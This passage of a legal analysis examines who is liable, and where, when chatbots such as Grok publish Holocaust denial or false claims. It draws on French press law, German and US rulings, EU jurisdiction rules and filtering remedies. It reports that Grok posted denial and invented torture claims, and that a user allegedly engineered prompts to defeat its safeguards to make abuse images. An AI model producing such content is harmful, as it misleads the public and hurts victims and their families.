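Those limits exclude a lot, as a case over a minister's tweet showed. On 1 May 2019 Christophe Castaner, then interior minister, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff. It soon emerged that marchers had entered the grounds while fleeing tear gas. Two Communist politicians asked the Paris court to have the tweet removed before that month's European election. The court refused on 17 May. It considered the tweet an exaggeration that was not "devoid of any link with real facts", and it saw no sign of artificial dissemination, such as paid promotion or the use of bots. It also noted that the press had contested the minister's account at once, so voters could judge it.

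This reasoning favours people who add false details to a real event over people who invent an event. Most false history has some link with real facts, as the Bataclan rumour does. Article 27 can cover a true story with false additions, whereas the 2018 law may exempt it as a partial inaccuracy.

The law also required large platforms to tell users during the election period who was paying to promote political content. As enacted, it punished breaches of this duty with up to a year in prison and a €75,000 fine (Légifrance, *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018*, 2018). Platforms also had to give users a way to report false information. The EU's Digital Services Act now regulates these matters across the Union, including how the largest platforms handle lawful falsehoods. France adapted its rules to the Act with a digital law of 21 May 2024, but the court order remains in force.

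### If Grok repeats the claim before the 2027 election

The special period opens three months before the first day of the month of the election. The presidential election is due in April 2027, so the period opens on 1 January 2027. It ends on the day of the round that decides the result. If parliamentary elections follow in June, another period opens on 1 March.

No period was open in November 2025. The next vote was the municipal elections of March 2026, which the procedure does not cover. Even if it did, the period would have begun on 1 December 2025, about two weeks after the anniversary of the attacks.

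Suppose Grok repeats its answer in February 2027. An applicant would argue that torture and mutilation are separate factual claims, which the forensic doctors ruled out, and not just a more vivid description of the shootings. X would probably cite the 2019 ruling, since the massacre happened and a police officer repeated the story to a parliamentary commission. The applicant seems to have the better argument, because medical evidence can objectively disprove the statement "there were knives and mutilations".

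Dissemination is harder to prove. Software writes Grok's replies, but the legal test is whether the *spreading* is automated, and one answer to one user's question is not a massive campaign. A network of bots reposting the answer thousands of times would fit the law much better. The judge would then consider whether the posts created a manifest risk to the vote. A general claim about 2015 might not, but the case would be stronger if the posts claimed that a candidate who held office then had covered up the torture.

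The electoral code also makes it a crime, under Article L. 97, to use false news to divert votes or persuade voters to stay at home. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The offence requires an effect on actual votes, which would be very difficult to trace to a chatbot's answer.

### What survivors and families can do

Defamation law protects reputation, not historical accuracy. The 1881 Press Law defines defamation as an allegation of fact that damages the honour or reputation of the person or body concerned. A false claim that terrorists mutilated a victim is cruel to the family, but it does not accuse the victim of anything, and Grok's answer named no victim. Officials would have a better claim over the alleged cover-up, but only if the text identified them or a particular public body. The ordinary time limit is again three months.

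The rule on the dead is stricter still. Article 34 of the 1881 Press Law punishes defaming or insulting a dead person only if the author meant to harm the honour or reputation of living heirs, a surviving spouse or a universal legatee (someone who inherits the whole estate). This protects historians, who could hardly write about collaborators or torturers if every descendant could sue. The family of a Bataclan victim would have to prove that a false claim by Grok was meant to harm them, though the user who prompted it probably didn't know they existed and Grok probably had no information about them.

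Article 34 does give the heirs a right of reply even without such intent. Online, however, a 2007 decree rules out the formal procedure on services that let people respond directly, as X does, so the family's right there amounts to little more than posting a reply under Grok's.

Relatives also cannot rely on the general rule that a person who causes harm through fault must repair it. The heirs of an army officer accused of torture in Algeria sued a magazine under this rule, and in July 2000 the full court of the Cour de cassation held that the rule cannot be used to repair abuses of free expression covered by the 1881 Press Law. Privacy law gives relatives a more limited option. In 2010 the same court ruled for the family of Ilan Halimi, a young man whom kidnappers had tortured and killed, against a magazine that had printed a photograph of him in captivity. That case involved a real image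 of a named person, whereas Grok's text contained no such image and named no one.

Families who mainly want a post taken down can use several civil procedures, but these work better against the denial of past crimes than against invented events. Article 50-1 of the 1881 Press Law lets a judge stop an online service quickly, but only for a fixed list of offences. The list includes denying crimes against humanity, so the article could cover the Auschwitz post, but it does not include false news. Ordinary urgent proceedings require imminent harm or a clearly unlawful disturbance, and they can take weeks.

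The most promising route is Article 6-3 of a 2004 law on the digital economy, which lets a court order anyone who can help prevent or end harm caused by online content to do so. The applicant must show harm, which a falsehood does not automatically cause. The impact study in the Sénat counts only 190 requests in 2024 to block, remove or delist online content. Courts ruled on 141 requests that year, granting 60 in full and 31 in part. The study gives an average of about seven months for such proceedings, but its tables show 2.4 months at first instance and 7.7 on appeal.

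### The bill on foreign interference

On 22 July 2026 the government proposed a bill that would allow faster court orders all year round. A judge could act against manifestly false or misleading claims that threaten serious and imminent harm to certain national interests, including security, defence, diplomacy and the working of institutions. The government's example is a fake video of a coup in France that circulated in December 2025. The claims would still have to be spread deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means. The bill would also extend the election procedure to local votes and replace the 48-hour deadline for rulings with one set by decree.

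The penalties for distorting a vote with false information would rise to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026). Anyone who did this in the interests of a foreign power, company or organisation could face up to six years.

The constitutional objection is serious because the Conseil constitutionnel, when it approved the 2018 procedure, gave weight to its applying only around elections, and the new order would remove that limit. The government answers that the Conseil also recognises the protection of the nation's fundamental interests as a constitutional requirement, but concedes in its impact study that it considered no other option. The study also cites a 2022 opinion on a Turkish bill, in which the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, called for statutory criteria for judging authenticity, to reduce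 the risk of political censorship.

Atlantico's *Délit “d’ingérence intérieure”* (2026) attacks a separate Sénat report, which proposed action against "domestic interference", as a system for monitoring opinion. By contrast, senators examining the government's bill thought it did not go far enough, according to *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères* (David, 2026), published on 20 October. It also reported that the interior minister had counted about a hundred digital operations against the election since the summer.

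The new order would do little for the Bataclan families. Their distress is not among the listed interests, and it would be hard to show that a rumour from 2016 poses an imminent threat to the state. A coordinated campaign that used the rumour to provoke violence might meet the test, because protecting the population is one of the listed interests.

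## Who is legally responsible for what a chatbot says?

Two German courts have held companies responsible for false statements that their AI systems published. Both were civil cases about reputation, and the claimants sought only an order to stop the statements. A French criminal court dealing with Grok's Auschwitz post would have a harder task, because the denial offence requires intent and French law normally lets prosecutors charge only individuals with it, not companies.

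Four parties could be held legally responsible for the post: the user whose message prompted it, xAI as the model's developer, X as the platform that displayed it, and the managers who ran those businesses. A court cannot try or fine Grok itself, because software has no legal personality.

### The French order of liability

French press law sets in advance who is legally responsible for a publication, so that a victim does not have to find out who wrote an anonymous article. In print, the publication director is the principal offender and the writer is an accomplice, as in the Onana case. The director is automatically responsible because the law assumes he approved the text. In an answer in the Assemblée nationale, the government concluded that a director who carries this risk is entitled to control what appears.

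A different rule applies online. Parliament wrote it for radio and television in 1985, as Article 93-3 of a 1982 law on broadcasting, and extended it to the internet in 2004. The article, which the Conseil constitutionnel (2011) quotes in a decision on its validity, sets this order:

1. the publication director, if the message was "fixed" before it reached the public;
2. failing that, the author;
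3. failing an author, the "producer" of the service.

Every online service must have a publication director. If a company provides the service, its chair, manager or legal representative holds the role by law, so the company can't avoid the rule by appointing nobody. If xAI provides Grok's replies on X, the obvious candidate is Musk, who headed the company in November 2025. If the replies are part of the service that X offers to Europeans, the director would be an officer of X's Irish company.

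The word "fixed" comes from broadcasting and excludes live speech. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2011-164 QPC du 16 septembre 2011* (2011) explains that a station's director is not criminally liable for what a listener says live on air. The same can apply to a discussion forum that puts messages online in real time without checking them first.

French courts interpreted the word "fixed" broadly in a case about France Info, a rolling-news station that had broadcast a defamatory claim about a former official's part in deporting Jews in 1942. The first bulletin was live, but the station kept repeating the item, and the courts treated the repeats as fixed. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found this interpretation "reasonably foreseeable" given how the station worked, according to a summary by the legal publisher Dalloz.

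Whether an automatic reply counts as live is debatable. Grok's software composes a text and then posts it, so the message literally exists before the public sees it. But the gap may last only seconds and nobody reads the text in between, whereas the condition is meant to give the director a chance to check it. The prosecution could answer that xAI chose to publish without a check, since a company can put a filter between its model and its account, while a radio station can't screen a caller's next sentence. That seems the better argument, and it would be stronger if Grok repeated the claim after the company had learned of the first post.

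Since 2009 directors have also had a defence for messages that users send to a clearly identified space for contributions. A director is not liable if he proves that he didn't know of the message or that he acted diligently once he did. This defence covers ordinary posts on X but seems unlikely to cover Grok's, because the company runs the account that publishes them.

If the director cannot be held liable, prosecutors must look for an author, and there may not be one. xAI's engineers wrote instructions but not the sentence about Zyklon B, and the user wrote only a prompt. The answer would change if the user had dictated the words, for instance by telling Grok to post a Holocaust denier's text verbatim.

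That leaves the producer, whom the Cour de cassation defines as the person who took the initiative of creating an online service for exchanging opinions on themes defined in advance. Whoever launched Grok's account on X did roughly this, although a general-purpose chatbot has no predefined themes. Scholars have attacked this form of liability as guilt without fault. The commentary quotes the press-law specialist Emmanuel Dreyer, who objected that the producer is held liable for a risk he created by opening the site, when risk cannot replace fault in criminal law.

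In 2011 the Conseil constitutionnel partly answered this objection by holding that a site's creator is not liable as producer merely because of a user's message that he didn't know about before it went online. The ruling concerned people who host others' conversations, and the Conseil's commentary notes that a forum's producer only creates the conditions in which others can speak. A company that publishes a chatbot's replies also supplies the words, so it has a weaker claim to that protection.

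### Whose intent counts?

French criminal law punishes carelessness only where a statute provides for it, and Article 24 bis doesn't. Courts usually infer a denier's intent from the text. But the wording of the Auschwitz post is evidence of how xAI trained and instructed the model, and only very indirect evidence of what any person meant.

The director's automatic liability is one way around the problem, because it rests on his position and doesn't require proof that he read the text. But the Conseil allows presumptions of guilt only exceptionally, and only if the accused can rebut them, the procedure respects the rights of the defence, and the facts make it reasonably likely that the accused is responsible. A newspaper's director could read each edition before it went to press, but the head of a chatbot company could not read every reply, as a defence lawyer would surely point out.

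Prosecutors could instead look for intent in the design. LDH and SOS Racisme blamed the way X had set its algorithms, and Justice Info reported that prosecutors would analyse how the AI functioned. An internal message telling engineers to let Grok deny the Holocaust would be powerful evidence of intent. xAI's published instruction about politically incorrect claims is much weaker evidence, since such claims include much more than denial. The company did have a warning about what Grok might write, from its antisemitic posts of July 2025, but failing to act on a warning is ordinarily carelessness, which isn't enough for this offence.

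### Can France prosecute the companies?

Article 121-2 of the French criminal code makes companies liable for offences that their governing bodies or representatives commit on their behalf. Press offences are the main exception. Article 43-1 of the 1881 Press Law, which a Sénat report reproduces, excludes corporate liability for offences for which liability follows the print order. Article 93-4 of the 1982 law does the same for those that follow the online order. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* (2020) notes that the press rules also extend to a few ordinary crimes, such as glorifying terrorism.

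Despite the exception, Article 44 of the 1881 Press Law makes a newspaper's owners liable for damages that a court awards against its director or writers. But that article covers newspapers and periodicals, and a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's account on a social network counts as either.

Read literally, the rule protects xAI and X Corp. from a denial charge but not their managers. However, according to Légipresse (2019), a French media-law journal, the Cour de cassation held on 18 June 2019 that the online order of liability does not apply to a foreign website aimed at the French public. Article 93-4 protects companies only for offences to which that order applies, so a prosecutor could argue that foreign companies lose the protection too. The companies could reply that the law exempts a type of offence, wherever the website is based, and that it would be odd if a foreign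 company were easier to prosecute than a French one for the same words. This reply is strong, but the Cour de cassation still needs to decide the point.

### "Facilitated" by Grok

On 6 May 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office asked investigating judges to take over its case against X. Its press release lists nine headings of suspected offences, the last of which is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok" (Parquet de Paris, 2026). It asked the judges to place five suspects under formal investigation: X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, X AI, Musk, and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive.

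In its release, the office doesn't say who is suspected of which offence. The three companies it names may be suspected only of other listed offences, such as unlawful data collection or complicity in possessing child-abuse images, so naming them doesn't show that the office thinks it can charge a company with denial. Naming Yaccarino doesn't link her to the Auschwitz post either. She left X in July 2025, four months before Grok published it, so she could not have been the publication director at the time.

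"Facilitated" is close to the legal definition of complicity. Under Article 121-7 of the criminal code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly facilitates the preparation or commission of an offence by helping with it. The same article covers a person who gives instructions to commit an offence. Article 93-3 expressly allows prosecutors to charge accomplices alongside the principal offender.

Yet the office wrote "complicity" for the child-abuse images but not for the denial, perhaps deliberately. With the images, the theory is presumably that users broke the law and the platform helped them. A complicity charge over the Auschwitz post would likewise need a principal offence, and it is unclear who committed one if the user only asked a question. The prosecution would also have to prove that the accomplice acted knowingly. By writing "facilitated by Grok", the office treats the chatbot as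 a means and leaves the judges to determine who, if anyone, used it.

### Why the hosting exemption probably doesn't help

Platforms could hardly exist if they were liable for every unlawful post from the moment a user published it. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 regulation on online services, therefore exempts a hosting service from liability for information a user provided. The exemption lasts as long as the service doesn't know the content is illegal, or removes it promptly after finding out. When the Conseil constitutionnel reviewed the earlier French rules in 2004, it similarly held that a host is not liable for ignoring a complaint unless the content is manifestly unlawful or a judge has ordered its removal. Denying that the Nazis used gas chambers for murder would count as manifestly unlawful in France.

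X can rely on the exemption when a user posts a denial, whether the user wrote it or copied it from Grok. Grok's own reply is different because the company's software produced it in response to the user's question. According to the DSA's preamble, the exemption is not available for information that comes from the service provider itself.

X's best counter-argument is that Grok automatically processes other people's writing at a user's request, much like a search engine. The comparison works for a list of links but less well for a reply that combines sources, particularly when the reply makes a claim found in none of them.

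If X lost the exemption, a French prosecutor would still have to prove every element of the denial offence, because Article 6 removes liability that would otherwise exist under national law but doesn't create any. The DSA's separate duties on systemic risk apply regardless of who wrote the content.

### The German rulings

The Hamburg case began with a reply that Grok posted in German on 6 August 2025. A user had been discussing state funding, and Grok listed institutions that supposedly depended on it, including Campact, a German campaigning association. Grok claimed that Campact received a "high share" of its money from federal funds, citing the news programme *Tagesschau* and parliamentary reports. Campact takes no state money, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that it doesn't even have charitable tax status.

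On 23 September, Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The court reasoned that users would take the reply as a statement of fact, especially because Grok advertised its answers as fact-based. It held xAI responsible for what appeared on the @grok account because xAI operated the account and, by presenting the statements there, had at least adopted them as its own (*zu eigen gemacht*, a standard concept in German media law).

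The order deals with AI authorship in only a few sentences. The court issued it as an interim measure without a hearing, and xAI, which had the burden of proving the claim true, submitted nothing on the facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* points out that the court could apply ordinary media law because Grok had published the statement on X. A private answer in Grok's own app would have raised other questions.

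A Munich court gave much fuller reasons in 2026, in a case against Google. In January, two related publishing companies found that searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview, the summary Google shows above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the word. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and confused it with other firms. The publishers complained twice, by email and through Google's form.

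LG München I (2026) ruled largely for the publishers on 28 May. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, because the software had assessed the search results and presented them in its own words and structure. More importantly, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court added that only Google could influence the algorithms, and that Google could have compared the overview with its sources. Google was therefore not merely a host, and the exemption in Article 6 of the DSA did not apply.

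Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement through further research doesn't normally excuse the person who made it. It also said that treating Google as a mere intermediary would leave a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites over a claim those websites had never made.

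Grok's answer about the Bataclan closely fits the Munich reasoning, because it also affirmed a claim that its cited sources did not support. But the Munich case depended on harm to a named business, and Grok's answer named no victim.

The two German rulings support the view that a chatbot's public words are the company's own, which would help a French prosecutor answer a defence that the company only hosts them. But they don't show that anyone at the company meant to publish a falsehood, because under German civil law a claimant doesn't have to prove fault to obtain an order against whoever caused an unlawful interference.

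### Walters v. OpenAI

An American court reached the opposite result on very different facts. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the case as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot had defamed someone. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, as Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) also reports.

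The judge gave several independent reasons. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, knew from experience that it invents things, and found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had also proved neither negligence nor the "actual malice" (knowledge that a statement is false, or reckless disregard for its truth) that American law requires public figures to prove, and he conceded that he had suffered no loss.

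Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent facts. The judge rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, however much care the developer took. That reasoning is directly relevant to the French question of intent, because knowing that a model will sometimes produce falsehoods is very different from intending a particular one.

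In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the American law professor Goldman considers the claim so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. Goldman also points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, little remains of this kind of litigation. The judge asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and decided that Walters had offered no evidence on the point. The ruling did not establish that a developer is a mere intermediary.

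The Georgia and Hamburg decisions conflict less than their outcomes suggest. In Georgia, one sceptical reader received the statement privately, and the claimant had to prove fault. In Hamburg, Grok's statement was public, and Campact sought only a court order to stop it. The Auschwitz post was public, like the statement in Hamburg, but a criminal court would require more proof of fault than either civil court did.

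### Is the user responsible?

xAI has taken the position that users answer for what they make with Grok. On 14 July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to create child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms of service. Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*, reports that police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, and that he could not immediately be reached for comment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, xAI alleges that he engineered prompts to defeat Grok's safeguards, and it wants damages and a permanent ban.

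The company also relies on an indemnity clause that requires users to cover costs their conduct causes xAI. It wants the man to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against it. The complaint describes Grok as a tool that "may be open and truth-seeking" but does not protect illegal conduct. It adds that xAI suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child-abuse material, which led to at least 244 arrests.

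Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) objects that xAI is suing someone for doing something its tool allowed, after Musk had publicly joined the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis. People whose images Grok altered argue similarly in their own suits, which seek to hold xAI liable for the pictures. Stanciuc also describes a claim before the High Court in London that tests whether the developer is legally responsible for what its users make.

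A user who deliberately produces illegal images is responsible for them, but that doesn't settle whether the company should have made them harder to produce. An indemnity clause only divides the cost between xAI and its customer. It doesn't stop a victim from suing xAI or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

The position is also less convincing for false history than for images. Someone who asks for an illegal picture wants the result, but someone who asks Grok what happened at Auschwitz may sincerely want to know and have no intent to deny anything. A user who coaxed Grok into a denial in order to spread it might be an accomplice, for having given instructions for the offence. Even then, the user's guilt would not clear the managers of xAI or X, because French law allows a court to convict several people over the same publication.

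## When can a French court judge a chatbot run from abroad, and how far can its orders reach?

A French criminal court can judge a foreign chatbot's statement if the statement is public and has a real connection with France. Grok's Auschwitz post easily meets that condition. The court's power to make orders is more limited, because EU law gives X's Irish company some protection from French rules, and an order to remove content should normally apply only in the country whose court issued it.

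### What makes an online offence French

French criminal law applies to offences committed in France. Under Article 113-2 of the *Code pénal* (2025), an offence counts as committed there if one of its elements took place there. If a swindler abroad tricks someone in Lyon into handing over money, the payment in Lyon makes the fraud a French offence. For speech offences, that element is publication, which happens wherever the public receives the words.

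That rule has no natural limit online, where people can read almost any page from anywhere. An older government answer in the Assemblée nationale said French courts had jurisdiction whenever a site's content was accessible in France. The Cour de cassation (2016) took a narrower view in a ruling of 12 July. Two sisters living in Japan had brought a South African man before a French criminal court for defamation, over two English-language texts about professional dealings in Japan, posted on the American crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The Poitiers appeal court held that French jurisdiction over the internet could not be universal, and that the pages had to be aimed at the French public (the targeting test).

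The Cour de cassation upheld the decision in slightly looser terms. It held that words are not published in France merely because they are accessible there, if nothing connects them with French territory. A connection other than the intended audience might therefore count. The court did not have to decide how much connection is enough, because everything in the case pointed to other countries.

Article 113-2-1, which Parliament added in June 2016, may offer a way to avoid the test. It treats a crime or *délit* (the more serious classes of French offence) as committed in France if it was carried out over an electronic network against a person living there or an organisation with its registered office there. Press offences such as defamation and denial are *délits*, so a literal reading includes them. Defaming a resident of Lyon on a Brazilian website would then fall under French criminal law,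 even if the site was written in Portuguese for Brazilians. It is unsettled whether French courts would read the article this broadly, and it could not have helped the sisters in Japan.

The article also fits denial poorly because it requires an offence against a particular person or organisation, and deniers usually name nobody. Survivors living in France could claim to be the victims, as could associations such as LDH that are allowed to take legal action over denial. But French courts must interpret criminal statutes strictly, and an association's right to join a case does not necessarily make it the victim. For the Auschwitz post, a prosecutor does not need this argument, because the targeting test is enough.

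### The same claim in French, in English and in private

The facts of the Auschwitz post are nearly all the opposite of those in the Kickstarter case. The post was written in French, on a platform with a French interface, many French users and an office in Paris. It also concerned a crime that French officials assisted by deporting Jews.

X could object that Grok, unlike a newspaper, doesn't aim at particular readers, because it answers in whatever language the user writes. The objection seems weak when a company offers its service to people in France and displays the replies to other users there. It is stronger if the French-speaking user lives in Montréal or Geneva, since a text in French isn't necessarily for readers in France. A court would then want to know where the user was, what the conversation was about and who saw the reply, and X's records could show much of that.

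If Grok had made the same claim about Auschwitz in English, the prosecution would have to rely on those other connections. They might be enough if a user in Paris had asked the question and French accounts had widely shared the answer. A conversation between Americans that a few people in France happened to read would be much more like the Kickstarter case. The Bataclan answer falls between these examples because it was in English but concerned an attack in Paris. The Cour de cassation's looser wording might allow a French court to treat that subject as a sufficient connection, but this would make little difference because neither the denial offence nor the false-news offence covers the answer.

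A chatbot's private answer to a user is probably not published in France or anywhere else. If the user posts a screenshot of it from Lyon, it is published in France, but the user is then the obvious suspect.

Civil claims follow different rules. Under EU law, a person whose reputation is harmed online can sue an EU-based publisher for all the damage in the courts of the country where that person's main interests lie. In a 2021 ruling on a dispute over the phrase "Polish death camps", the EU's Court of Justice limited this rule to texts that allow readers to identify the claimant. A Bataclan family would therefore struggle to use it against X's Irish company, since Grok named no victim. Article 14 of the French civil code lets French citizens sue foreigners in France, including American companies such as xAI, but the family would then have difficulty finding a legal rule that Grok's answer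 broke.

### Germany's attempt to reach an Australian website

In 2000 Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), claimed a wider reach over Holocaust denial from abroad. Fredrick Töben, a German-born Australian citizen, ran a website in Australia that denied the Holocaust. According to The Irish Times' *Germans outlaw all neo-Nazi websites whatever the origin*, a lower court had held that German law did not cover the site. The BGH overturned that decision on 12 December.

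German criminal law applies if the offender acted in Germany or if a result that forms part of the offence occurred there. Töben had written and uploaded the texts in Australia, so the case depended on whether a result had occurred in Germany. The German denial offence doesn't require an actual disturbance of the peace, only words capable of causing one. According to the headnote in BGH's *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2001), the court found that a result still occurs in Germany if a foreigner puts his own denial on a foreign server that people in Germany can access, and the words are specifically capable of disturbing the peace there.

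The Irish Times overstated the ruling when it described it as extending German law to every website accessible in Germany, because the court also required a danger to the peace there. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, noted that the ruling also applied only to authors who publish their own views. That would have made the precedent difficult to apply to Grok, whose denial expressed no identifiable person's view.

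The reasoning had a weak point, since a possible disturbance is not an event that happens in a particular place. On 3 May 2016 another panel of the BGH held that the capacity to disturb the peace is therefore not a "result", and so cannot turn a denial made abroad into an offence committed in Germany. Since January 2021, a German law has again covered some denials made abroad, but only by offenders who are German or have their livelihood in Germany. An Australian in Töben's position would now probably escape liability, as would an American engineer at xAI.

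French law probably reaches further than German law today, even though the French targeting test was meant as a restriction. French courts look for the place of publication, which can be where the intended readers are, and they do not require a separate result.

### Why X's address in Dublin matters

Under the EU's country-of-origin principle, in Article 3 of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, the member state where an online service is established is mainly responsible for regulating it. Other member states may restrict the service only on limited grounds, so it does not have to follow different rules in each country. X counts as established in Ireland because of its Dublin company.

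A provider established in the United States cannot rely on this protection, as the law firm commentary *CJEU further shapes the country of origin principle*, from Baker McKenzie, points out. A French court may therefore have to decide whether Grok's replies on X come from the Irish company or from xAI.

The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the principle strictly in *Google Ireland v. KommAustria*, decided on 9 November 2023. A 2021 Austrian law required communication platforms to set up systems for reporting and checking potentially illegal content, with fines of up to €10 million. The Irish companies of Google, Meta and TikTok objected. The court's press release, *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), explains that a member state may not impose general and abstract obligations on a whole category of services based elsewhere in the Union. Such rules would encroach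 on Ireland's powers and subject the platforms to several different laws.

France argued that criminal law was different, warning that member states would otherwise have to treat the same offence differently online and offline. Szpunar (2025), advising the Court in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025*, expressed some sympathy for this argument but rejected it. The directive lists the subjects it excludes, and criminal law is not among them. If criminal law were exempt, a state could avoid the principle by attaching a criminal penalty to its rules for online services.

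The Court agreed with this on 16 June 2026, in a case about two Czech companies that run pornographic websites. French criminal law forbids anyone to let minors see such material, and the French media regulator, Arcom, can order a particular site to install an age check. According to ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), France cannot apply that general ban to providers established in other member states, but notices to individual companies may qualify for an exception. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026) sets out the conditions. The measure must pursue a recognised aim such as public policy, be proportionate, and target a specific service that actually harms that aim. Except in urgent cases, France must first ask the home state to act, and notify both that state and the European Commission.

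### Can France still apply the denial offence to X?

Article 24 bis is also a general criminal prohibition. Baker McKenzie cites a ban on distributing certain content, punishable by a fine or criminal penalty, as an example of a rule that can no longer bind services based in other member states. On that reading, French prosecutors could not use the denial offence against X's Irish company, and probably not against an officer who runs its service.

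The prosecution would have a serious reply, because the directive allows measures to fight incitement to racial or religious hatred, and French law presumes that Holocaust denial incites such hatred. The directive also exempts court proceedings and criminal investigations from the duty to approach the home state first. Szpunar concluded that states can apply their criminal law without giving notice if they meet the substantive conditions. A prosecution over one chatbot answer is at least directed at a particular service. Moreover, the June ruling concerned a duty to control access to a website, not words that a company's own software had published.

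Baker McKenzie's reading follows the Court's language more closely, but it fits awkwardly with the DSA, which lets each member state decide what content is illegal. That freedom would have much less effect if the country-of-origin principle stopped a state from applying its decision to services based elsewhere in the Union. The firm acknowledges this tension, and the Court did not resolve it.

The principle protects providers of online services, not everyone who uses them. A person in Lyon who posts a denial on X cannot rely on the platform's Dublin base to avoid French law, and neither can xAI, because it is an American company. Whether the Irish company can do so remains uncertain.

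France also keeps the power to act against individual services. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that in July 2025, before the Court's ruling, the Conseil d'État reinstated the age-check duty for 17 pornography distributors based in other member states. Ordering the removal of one post is simpler because, according to the DSA's preamble, orders against specific items of illegal content do not in principle restrict a provider's freedom to offer its service across borders. A French judge could therefore order X's Irish company to remove the Auschwitz post without first asking Ireland to do it.

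### Does a French order stop at the border?

The leading case on this question began when CNIL, the French data-protection authority, ordered Google to remove links about certain people from every version of its search engine worldwide. In 2016 CNIL fined Google €100,000 for refusing. Google had removed the links from its European versions and offered to hide them from people searching in the EU.

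In *Google v. CNIL*, on 24 September 2019, the Court of Justice held that EU law requires a search engine that grants a request to remove links to do so across the Union, but not worldwide. Many other countries do not recognise a right to have links removed, or balance it differently against the public's access to information. The Court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those interests. The Conseil d'État annulled CNIL's fine against Google in March 2020 because no French statute authorised orders for worldwide removal and CNIL had not weighed those interests.

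Nine days after that judgment, the Court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, a case about a Facebook user who had called the Austrian Green politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other insults. The Court held that a national judge may order a hosting service to remove an unlawful post, identical copies and posts with essentially the same message. The e-Commerce Directive does not prevent the judge from giving that order worldwide effect, as long as the order respects international law.

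Both judgments permit worldwide orders without requiring them, but the DSA is more restrictive. Under Article 9, the territorial scope of an order against illegal content must not exceed what is strictly necessary to achieve its objective. Under the preamble, an order should in principle apply only in the state that issued it. It may go further if the content's illegality comes directly from EU law, or if the rights at stake require a wider scope, taking other countries' interests into account.

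An order about Holocaust denial would therefore normally cover France only. EU law requires member states to criminalise some forms of denial, but Grok's post is illegal in France because of France's own statute. A judge who wanted a worldwide order would have to explain why blocking the post only in France left someone's rights unprotected. The judge might point to survivors who live abroad, but some of them live in countries, above all the United States, where the law protects the speech the order would remove.

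### What a chatbot company could do to comply

Deleting the post is the simplest remedy, and it affects every country. X stores one copy of a reply and shows it to anyone who opens the page, so a deletion made to comply with French law also removes the text for readers in Texas. Deleting the post does not change how Grok answers, so if Grok tends to repeat denial literature, another user can get a similar reply minutes later.

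X can also leave the post online but hide it in France. The platform, then called Twitter, introduced a tool for this in 2012 and first used it that year to withhold a neo-Nazi group's account in Germany. Such geo-blocking relies on location data such as a user's internet address or the country in their account settings, and people can get round it with software that makes them appear to be elsewhere. However, in *Google v. CNIL* the Court asked only for measures that prevent or seriously discourage access. A Paris judge had accepted similarly imperfect blocking in 2000, when ordering Yahoo to keep French users away from its auctions of Nazi objects.

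Geo-blocking works differently for a stand-alone chatbot, because there is no stored post to hide. The company has to recognise that a question comes from France and apply the restriction as the model answers. That would not be enough for a chatbot built into a social network such as X, where a user in Chicago may ask the question and a user in Marseille may read the reply. The company would also have to check the finished reply before showing it in France.

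A filter, meaning a second program that checks each draft reply, can block future answers that deny the existence of the gas chambers, either for readers in France or for everyone. A list of forbidden phrases would miss most of these answers, because a language model can word the same claim in many ways. The list would also block legitimate answers that quote deniers to refute them. The filter therefore has to recognise what a reply asserts, and it will make some mistakes. If it is too strict, a pupil who asks how historians answered Faurisson may get a refusal.

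*Glawischnig-Piesczek* only partly fits this method. The Court allowed orders against equivalent content on the condition that the host did not have to assess each post itself and automated tools could do the search. An order forbidding a precisely defined claim, such as that the Auschwitz gas chambers were used only for disinfection, would come closer to meeting that condition than an order against "Holocaust denial" in general.

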